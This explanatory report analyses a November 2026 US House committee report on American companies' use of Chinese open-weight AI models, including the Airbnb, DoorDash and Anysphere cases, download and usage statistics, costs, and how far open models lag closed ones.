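# The November 2026 House report on Chinese open-weight AI models

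## What the committees investigated and what they concluded

*Beijing's AI Playbook* is a report of about 50 pages on American companies' use of Chinese artificial intelligence. The chairmen of two US House committees, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, released it on 20 November 2026. They mainly argue that American businesses are building on Chinese AI models because the models are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American ones, and that this will create a dependence that is slow and costly to undo. They compare it to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove. They also accuse major Chinese developers of copying part of their models' ability from American systems.

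### Open and closed models

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that runs it. The model learns the weights in training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and customers' programs send requests there through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reserves the term "fully open-source" for models whose developers also release their code and training data. Someone can therefore run an open-weight model without knowing what code and data were used to make it.

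Suppose a furniture retailer wants software that drafts replies to customers' complaints. With a closed model, the retailer sends every complaint through the API to the developer's machines and pays according to use. With an open-weight model, an engineer at the retailer downloads the weights and loads them onto servers that the retailer owns or rents, and the complaints stay there. The developer receives no money and may never learn that the retailer exists. The retailer can then train the model further on a few thousand of its own past replies, so that the drafts follow its returns policy. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. The retailer could also sell the fine-tuned model to other shops under a new name. The developer can't easily take the model back. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a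 downloaded model can remain in use even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

A Chinese model can run outside China, and much of the argument over the report is about where the models run. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee wrote to the rental company Airbnb to ask whether it accessed each Chinese model through an API, hosted it on its own infrastructure, or used a third-party inference provider, a company that runs models for others. Customers' data goes to a Chinese developer's servers if the API connects to them, but it can stay in the United States if the company or an American provider hosts the model.

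In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the House Select Committee on China defined open-weight models as lacking guardrails. That definition is inaccurate, because many of these models are trained to refuse harmful requests. The chairmen described the problem more accurately in the report's foreword, where they wrote that people who hold the weights can remove those safeguards.

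### Who wrote the report, and what force it has

Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chairs the Homeland Security Committee, which oversees federal work on homeland security. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the Select Committee, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party and makes recommendations. Other committees handle the legislation.

No Democrat signed the report. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), names only the two chairmen as releasing it. They also signed the foreword, and theirs are the only signatures on the three letters they sent to companies during the investigation. Those letters direct questions to majority staff and list the senior Democrats, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, only as recipients of copies. By contrast, the Select Committee's April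 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was released jointly by Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, according to the South Asian Herald's *Congressional Report Flags China's DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*.

Members of both parties took part in a July 2026 war game on AI-enabled cyber threats, so the missing signatures do not show that Democrats reject the report's concerns. Among other things, the war game examined what would follow if the PRC obtained AI on the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

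The report has no legal force, and its recommendations take effect only if Congress legislates or the executive branch acts. In part of it, the chairmen urge President Trump to promote cheaper American AI, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They made the appeal hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, where he had met Xi Jinping and struck a warm tone towards China.

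The report does not find wrongdoing by the American companies in it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies broke a law. The Department of War had listed the Chinese technology group Alibaba, an investor in the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, as a Chinese military company. During the investigation, the chairmen conceded in writing to the delivery company DoorDash that this listing does not prohibit private firms from using Moonshot's models.

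### The investigation, April to November 2026

The committees opened their inquiry on 29 April 2026. Six days earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued a memorandum accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The House Committee on Homeland Security cited that memorandum and a March hearing on Chinese AI and robotics in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

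The first letters went to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Both were already in the news for using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had publicly called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap". In March an independent developer discovered that Composer 2, a model Anysphere sold as its own, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The chairmen asked Airbnb to identify every Chinese model it had deployed or tested, hand over any security evaluation of the weights, and show how much customer data the models had processed. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee made sharper requests of Anysphere, including one for internal communications about whether and when to tell customers where Composer 2 came from. Both companies had until 13 May to produce documents and until 20 May to brief the committees in person. The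 letters were requests, not subpoenas, so neither company was legally required to answer.

In April, the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the House Select Committee on China quoted Moolenaar's warning that Chinese AI companies could give their government the data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere. Chesky responded publicly on 20 May, the deadline for the briefing. According to Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026), he said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and that no Chinese company had access to its data.

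Chesky has a good point about models running on servers that Airbnb controls. A model's developer cannot see the data the model processes there unless the surrounding software sends it back. Moolenaar's statement did not distinguish this arrangement from access through a remote API, but the letter to Airbnb did, since its passage on data exposure concerned remote access.

On 31 July the chairmen extended the inquiry to DoorDash, whose co-founder Andy Fang had written on X on 6 July about the company's AI code reviewer. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, the reviewer gave lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to an Anthropic model. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of running a covert platform to distil American models.

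In their letter to DoorDash, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee nonetheless acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to use such models, and that running them on infrastructure the user chooses may reduce some risks to data. They added that evidence of illicit distillation would not by itself establish that a model contains malicious code. They asked DoorDash for an inventory of every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025, its test results, any plans to replace the models, and anything it had reconsidered after Kratsios's statement. The documents were due on 14 August and a briefing a week later.

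One sentence of that letter differs between the copy sent to DoorDash and the Select Committee's press release of the same day. In the DoorDash copy, the chairmen want a federal approach that would "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, but the press release quotes the word as "reduce." The November report is closer to the press release, since the chairmen now want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with waivers only in narrow cases.

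All three companies gave the committees documents and briefed committee staff, IANS reports. The committees ended near Chesky's position on data, accepting that a company that hosts the models in the United States is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China. They now rely more on other concerns, chiefly dependence, the origin of the models' abilities, and behaviour that a buyer might not notice.

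### What an outsider can check

The chairmen list their sources in the foreword. They received documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings from the companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted developers of leading AI models and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. They drew on published research as well, including a joint advisory on distillation that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also mentions congressional hearings.

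Much of this can be checked. Anyone can read the September advisory, the White House memorandum, the hearings and the models' licences. Claims about how a particular Chinese model behaves are unusually easy to test, because a researcher with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. The origin of Composer 2 is also well established, since an outsider found it and Anysphere confirmed it.

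The companies' figures are harder to verify. The committees relied on Airbnb for the figure of about 80,000 exchanges a day handled by its Chinese models. The report's public annexes instead cover the developer Zhipu's relation to a Chinese military cyber force and state support for Chinese developers. But Airbnb had little reason to exaggerate its use of Chinese technology to a hostile inquiry, so its figure is more likely to be accurate than a marketing claim.

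Readers cannot check the roundtables, the classified briefings or the classified annex, so they can only decide how far to trust the chairmen's account of them. The committees also privately consulted American developers of leading models, who know more than almost anyone about attempts to copy their systems but also compete with the cheap Chinese models under examination. Claims that rest on a developer's word therefore need support from another source.

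The choice of companies also limits what the investigation can prove. The committees noticed all three because their use of Chinese models was already public, through an executive's remark, an outsider's discovery or a post on X. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", as Bot Mutiny notes. Three such cases can show in detail how a large American company comes to run a Chinese model, but the committees need other data to show how many companies do so.

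### The five findings

The committees' findings, in the order in which they present them, are these:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models for their cost, the freedom to customise them and performance close to that of the best systems, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
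3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to capabilities they extracted from American models, while American firms help to supply their training data.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open-weight distribution, with state policy and capital behind it, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and the stage of making money from that dependence has begun.
5. The risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

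The committees devote about seven pages to Beijing's strategy, about two to extraction from American models and about one to the extent of American use, although a government's intentions are the hardest of these matters to establish from outside. The twelve recommendations fill about twelve pages, more than any single finding, and range from building American open-weight models to penalising illicit extraction.

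## How Chinese models enter American products and why they are hard to trace

In their first finding, the committees call Chinese models "widely used across the American economy." The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee write in the report's foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The models' use is hard to track because an investigator loses some evidence at each of these steps.

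### From a download to a finished product

American companies usually get Chinese models from Hugging Face, a U.S. website where developers have published more than two million models. The engineer at the furniture retailer would find a Qwen model there and download the files. The site publicly counts downloads, but it doesn't show who took the files or what for.

The files may not come from Alibaba. Hobbyists and small firms republish popular models in more convenient forms, often by quantising them (rounding the weights so the model fits on cheaper hardware). Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranked one republishing account, Unsloth, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site by the summer of 2026, behind Qwen and Google. Many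 of Unsloth's releases extend Qwen. A retailer that downloads one has Unsloth as its supplier, although the file name will usually still mention Qwen.

Quantising also defeats the simplest technical check, which is to compare the cryptographic hash of the retailer's file with that of the file Alibaba published. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, but if the hashes differ, the retailer learns only that somebody changed something. Fine-tuning also changes the hash because it alters the weights, so once the retailer has trained Qwen on its old customer replies, its engineers' notes may be the only record of the link to Alibaba.

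Developers who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can label it with the model they started from, and public counts of derivatives depend on these labels. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. Its summer count was 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba gave a total of more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported. All these counts leave out unpublished models, such as one that a company has trained on its own customers' complaints and has little reason to upload.

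Some models also have no single country of origin. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes how DeepSeek transferred the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller models. DeepSeek built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and others on Meta's Llama 3. The Llama-based versions are American base models that a Chinese developer has retrained, so a company that fine-tunes one could defensibly label it American or Chinese.

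The company then gives the model a product name and doesn't have to keep the original one. Customers see a "support assistant" or a "code reviewer" and reach the model only through that product. A product may also use several models. DoorDash's code reviewer, for instance, sends some tasks to a Chinese model and others to an American one, so users can't tell from the product's name which model wrote a given comment. If another business builds on the product, its list of suppliers shows the American seller, and nobody further down the chain has a document that mentions China unless that seller volunteers the information.

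A complete record would contain roughly what the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee requested in their July letter to DoorDash: each model's developer and exact version, any quantisation or other modification, where it ran, the source of the files and the hash used to verify them. An engineer can write all of this down in minutes on the day of the download, but reconstructing it after the model has passed through two products may be impossible. The committees therefore now propose an "AI bill of materials" to accompany the product.

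### Use without payment at Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned for this task, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

These large numbers fit what Chesky had said in public. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) cites Chesky's October 2025 remark that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen. In a later Bloomberg interview, carried by ArcaMax, Chesky added that Airbnb mainly used a variety of open models, including American ones. The volumes don't show what share of Airbnb's AI work uses Qwen.

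This use does not show up in payments to Chinese developers. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Airbnb's provider bills it for the American computing that runs Qwen, and Alibaba earns nothing from the arrangement. A market survey that ranked AI suppliers by revenue would therefore give Alibaba no share of Airbnb's business, even though Alibaba's models carry out some 330,000 tasks a day there. The committees also concluded that spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use the technology.

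DoorDash's case suggests that even a company that talks openly about its AI can keep much of its use of Chinese models out of public view. Its public posts in July, as Quartz (2026) reported, concerned one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way.

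DoorDash defined non-trivial as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny. That is a small amount for a large company, and 25 families at the minimum come to only $125,000. But $5,000 can pay for a lot of text because models of this kind are cheap to run. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives a price of about $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for Kimi K2.5. At that rate, $5,000 pays for about four billion tokens.

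A cost threshold is also an odd measure of importance, because one expensive experiment would pass it and a small model that sorts millions of short messages at low cost might not. The figure of 25 is good evidence that DoorDash routinely uses Chinese models, but weak evidence of how much it relies on them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take up to six months and replacing most of the others would take almost no time, which is better evidence of its reliance. The chairmen had also asked for each model's monthly volume of requests and tokens, which would measure use more directly than cost.

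### How an outsider identified Composer 2

Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models in their own operations, while Anysphere sold a model built on one. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for writing software, inside its Cursor coding tool, and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence". It said it had made the model by further training "a base model", but did not name the base.

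Within hours, an independent developer examining the traffic between Cursor and Anysphere's servers found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee note in their letter to Anysphere that the company confirmed the origin only after this discovery. Aman Sanger, one of Anysphere's founders, then called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

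The discovery depended on luck, although the episode is sometimes told as a story about how quickly such things come out. The developer found a label that Anysphere's engineers had left in place. If the label had been neutral, the traffic would not have identified the model, and an outsider would have had to compare Composer 2's behaviour with that of known models, looking for shared quirks and mistakes. That method can raise a strong suspicion but rarely proves which model was used. Cursor's users are also programmers, some of whom enjoy taking software apart, whereas few people inspect the traffic of a holiday-rental chatbot. In Airbnb's case, the model's name could easily stay on the server, where users would not see it.

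Anysphere built Composer 2 by adding its own training to Kimi, so a useful record of the model's origin would have to mention both the base model and the later training. It is harder to tell how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from each, but the answer matters for the committees' later argument about hidden risks.

The chairmen told Anysphere that Cursor had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers, and that over half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. These figures are an upper limit on the reach of Composer 2, because Cursor also offers other models. Even so, Cursor shows how one company's choice of base model can affect thousands of others that had no part in the decision. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, singled out Cursor's Kimi-based model as especially worrying because large defence contractors use Cursor's tools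 to write government software.

The statement that no money went to a Chinese developer applies only to Airbnb and DoorDash. In April the chairmen asked Anysphere about its dealings, including any commercial terms for Kimi K2.5, with Moonshot and with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for others.

### What the download figures count

The committees also cite statistics to show how common the practice is. The most prominent, as Bot Mutiny reports it, is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year.

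The number matches one that Hugging Face published about its own site in March 2026. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of that publication, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026. If the committees used Hugging Face's number, their "preceding year" ended nine months before they released the report.

Other counts of downloads from the same site have produced very different shares. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Hugging Face, described in ARY News' *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals*, calculated shares of all downloads over a year. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted only downloads of recently uploaded models, for up to a year after each model's release.

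| Count | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Hugging Face, reported by ARY News | One year, to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Praas and colleagues, recently uploaded models only | 2025 | over 45% | not given |
| Hugging Face, US share from daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |

The MIT study's 17.1% and Hugging Face's 41% for China probably differ in part because they are shares of different totals. Chinese and American models together account for about 33% of downloads in the MIT study and 77.5% in Hugging Face's March figures. Hugging Face also reports that about half of all downloads in the site's history went to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. The MIT study probably kept these downloads in its total, and the March figures probably left most of them out. If only Chinese and American models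 are counted, China's share is 52% in the MIT study and 53% in the March figures. China's narrow lead over the United States is therefore better supported than the 41% figure.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Software teams run automated tests that may download the same model each time, and Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the counts for small models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, compared with about a trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Models of the median size typically do jobs such as search and tagging documents.

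People do download the very large models. Hugging Face cites an adjusted comparison in which the typical top-ten model of one to nine billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as models above 100 billion. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used afterwards. Anysphere could have downloaded Kimi K2.5 once and served it to every Cursor user, adding one download to the total. A test script that fetched a tiny Qwen model every hour would have added more than 8,000 in a year.

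More recent figures show a wider lead for Qwen. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Alibaba's models had passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. This comparison overstates Qwen's lead, because Alibaba's total covers every platform and the other two cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, China's official trade-promotion body, reports about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, which is still about five times Google's total and nine times Meta's. It also describes the three billion as a cumulative total rather than a six-month one.

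For the committees' purposes, the main weakness of these statistics is that they are worldwide and do not separate downloads by American companies from those by users in other countries. Hugging Face observes that people tend to use models from their own region most. The various counts are also not fully independent. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models that also puts Chinese ones ahead, draws mainly on the same public data from Hugging Face.

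### The claim of 30% of "global AI workloads"

When the chairmen opened the inquiry, they wrote to Anysphere that Chinese models had reportedly grown from about 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security repeated the claim in its press release. Both footnotes in the letter lead to the same post on Medium, where anyone can publish.

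The figures almost certainly come from OpenRouter, a service that lets a developer's program use hundreds of models through one account and switch between them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. The paper found that the weekly share of open-weight Chinese models was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% "in some weeks" of the following year. The average over the whole year was about 13%.

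The chairmen thus present a peak as an end point. Other figures in the study suggest that 30% was not the normal level even in late 2025. By then, open-weight models from all countries had reached about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. If Chinese models had held a steady 30%, they would have left only a few percent for open models from elsewhere, which had averaged 13.7% over the year.

Treating one company's traffic as "global AI workloads" is a bigger problem. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who type questions into ChatGPT and businesses, such as banks, that buy models directly from their developers. Its customers are disproportionately developers who like to compare models and prices, so they are more likely than most users to try a cheap new model. More than half of the usage came from outside the United States. More than half of the traffic to open models was role-play and storytelling,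 whereas the committees are concerned about enterprise systems and critical infrastructure.

Aubakirova and colleagues call their data representative of large-scale use, but in their limitations section they describe it as partial because it leaves out enterprise use and models running on a company's own systems. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models in those settings, so the statistic the chairmen used to show the spread of these models would have left out most of what their investigation later found.

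It can also undercount because the researchers classified models by where the developer is based. Their ranking credits 1.13 trillion tokens to TNGTech, a German firm, so that traffic counts as non-Chinese even though the firm's best-known models combine several versions of DeepSeek.

Newspapers had treated OpenRouter's figures as global figures before the chairmen did. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented the models' peak share on OpenRouter as their share of the world's use. In May 2026 a columnist went further in QOSHE's *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race*, calling Kimi K2.6 the most widely used AI in the world because it had led OpenRouter's ranking for two weeks. The investor Tunguz, who has also analysed OpenRouter's 2026 data, concludes more cautiously that open models from all countries still handle only a fraction of the work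 that AI models do.

Chinese models did grow very quickly among the developers who use OpenRouter. This matters because developers often adopt a tool before their employers do, but it supports a much smaller claim than the one in the letter.

### How widely American companies use the models

Most of the evidence about American companies concerns start-ups. In his July letter, Cotton cited one report's estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. Taken literally, that would include start-ups that don't make AI products, such as restaurant-booking and biotech firms, so the estimate may describe a narrower group. It also doesn't cover established companies.

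More concretely, TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that 179 start-ups signed a letter in July asking the Trump administration not to ban or tightly restrict foreign-made models. Signing doesn't prove that a firm uses a Chinese model, but companies seldom lobby for access to something they don't plan to use. Hugging Face says that over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts, which shows an interest in open models but doesn't show which developers' models interest them.

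The three companies in the report are not representative of the American economy. All are internet or software businesses with large engineering teams, which can download a model, adapt it and keep it running. A county hospital or a water utility usually can't. If Chinese models have reached such places, they probably arrived inside software that someone else built, which is the route that leaves the fewest records. The case studies are therefore least informative about the critical infrastructure that the committees most want to protect.

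Chinese models can fairly be called "widely used" among software and internet companies, based on the cases, the start-ups' letter and the growth on OpenRouter. Use "across the American economy" is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The difficulty of tracking use doesn't support the committees' claim, because hidden use could be extensive or slight. DoorDash turned out to have 25 Chinese model families when the public knew of one, but the committees had picked DoorDash because it was already known to use them. Asking a random sample of American firms for the same inventory would show how widely the models are used far better than any count of downloads.

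## Why companies choose Chinese models

American companies could pay for closed American models or download open American ones instead of using Chinese models. The committees attribute the choice of Chinese models to cost, customisation and performance. Open-weight models from any country can be customised and are usually inexpensive. Performance better explains why companies so often choose Chinese ones, because most of the best open-weight models since 2025 have been Chinese.

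### What the models cost

The developer of a closed model controls access to it and so sets the price, which has to cover research and training as well as the cost of running the model. Any company with suitable machines can sell access to an open-weight model if the licence allows it, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the running cost. Hosting is now a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one American host, Fireworks AI, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The committees also say that state support helps Chinese developers to sustain heavy losses.

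The models' design also keeps costs down. Many large open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always active, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Each token needs only 55 billion of the model's 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, found that a wide range of Chinese developers were prioritizing efficient models that others could deploy flexibly.

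Hosts usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written for Ergo, according to Fried's *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026). Some models cost much less per million tokens read. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists MiMo-V2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, at 14 cents and Meta's older Llama 4 Scout at 10 cents.

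Open models tend to cost less than closed models with similar scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared list prices from August and found an open model that cost 30% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a general index. The best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower.

Airbnb, which produces about 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls a day, illustrates the effect of such differences. If each case or call is 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and each summary is 200 tokens, the model processes 500 million input tokens a day and generates 50 million output tokens.

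| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Chinese, open-weight) | about $1.20 for all tokens | $660 |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | $1 read, $3 written | $650 |
| Hypothetical closed model | $3.33 read, $10 written | $2,167 |

The closed model's prices are estimated by assuming that Ergo costs 30% as much, the ratio Mozilla found for Fable 5. On these assumptions, the American and Chinese open models would each save Airbnb about $1,500 a day, or $550,000 a year, a small sum for a company of its size. Ergo, the American model, did not exist when Airbnb chose Qwen.

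Price matters more when a model works as an agent, because it reads and writes tokens at every step of a long task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost of such work in October on a mix of coding, science, office and knowledge tasks. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and cost $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting, which lets the model reason longest before answering. At that price, 10,000 tasks a day would cost about $100,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task, or $12,700 a day for the same 10,000 tasks.

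A company can therefore cut its bill by seven-eighths and still use a closed American model. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored well above the best open-weight model on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which got 46. Amazon (2026) put the cost per task at $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.41 for Ergo on its own coding tasks. These costs are not directly comparable with Artificial Analysis's because the tasks differ, but they give little reason to assume that a leading Chinese model is much cheaper than every good closed one for difficult work.

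### Control over the model and the data

The furniture retailer can keep its fine-tuned model indefinitely. A closed developer may also offer fine-tuning, but the customised model stays on the developer's servers, and the retailer loses it if either ends the contract. Holding the weights also gives the retailer control over customer data, which matters even more to a hospital or a bank.

A buyer with its own copy is also protected from changes by the supplier. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, alter its behaviour or withdraw the version a customer has spent months testing. A downloaded model stays as it was, but its faults also remain unless the buyer installs a newer version. In their July announcement about DoorDash, the chairmen themselves listed "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among the reasons for choosing Chinese models.

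But running a large model privately can be expensive. The smallest version of Ergo's files takes up 626 gigabytes, so the retailer would need several specialised processors just to hold it in memory, and would pay for them even at night, when few customers complain. Gupta's *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* describes self-hosting as the more expensive option, which businesses accept to keep their data in house. A company can avoid much of this expense by using a smaller model or, as Airbnb does, running the model on an American provider's servers.

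### How far the models are behind

Researchers often describe the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning the time an open model takes to match a score a closed one has reached. The leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the lag also roughly measures how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Kyle Chan, a witness at a Select Committee hearing in April 2026, put the gap between the two countries at "several months or more". More precise estimates range from three to five months.

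| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Scores on one long-running index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, reported by Mozilla, September 2026 | Average gap on Epoch's general index | about 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |

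*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The method counts only released models, so the real gap between developers may be larger.

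Whether the lag is shrinking is less clear. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to past scores on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the prediction because the average over 18 benchmarks had hardly moved. On that date, Raschka found a lag of three months. Raschka's earlier figures show no steady decline either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

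The gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the best open model's distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on, so the older scores may have overstated open models' abilities. But the firm also added difficult scientific work, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% against the leader's 63%. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

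Ordinary users see a much smaller difference. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that the highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked only 22nd in the week of 16 to 22 November, but its score of 1,488 was just 39 points below the leader's 1,527. A gap of that size means that voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. These votes measure taste rather than ability, and few voters are likely to be testing a model on a day's work.

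"Near-frontier" is therefore a fair description of these models for much commercial work, though it overstates their ability on the hardest tasks. A company that summarises complaints gains little from a model that is better at research physics. DoorDash follows this logic in splitting code review between Kimi and an Anthropic model. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. By contrast, they say, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the enormous attention it drew in January 2025.

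### The best American open-weight models

According to Bot Mutiny, the committees reported that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Bot Mutiny does not name or date the ranking or say what it measured. The other three models ahead must have come from outside China, which rules out Artificial Analysis's October index and Arena's overall tables for mid-November, where more than three closed American models ranked above every Chinese one. The Vals Index is a better candidate, since Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed Kimi K3 third on it in August, behind two Claude models. The committees may also have used a ranking of only open-weight models, with three from other countries.

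In 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model on Arena, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture given in October, includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. The last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, and all four entries for 2026 are Chinese.

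Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the committees published their report. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's announcement, and Ergo beats GLM 5.3 on eight of the nine. But Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and chose which models to include, leaving out DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, so the exact order is uncertain. Raschka's comparison, which uses Artificial Analysis's scores, also puts Ergo behind Kimi, by about three months.

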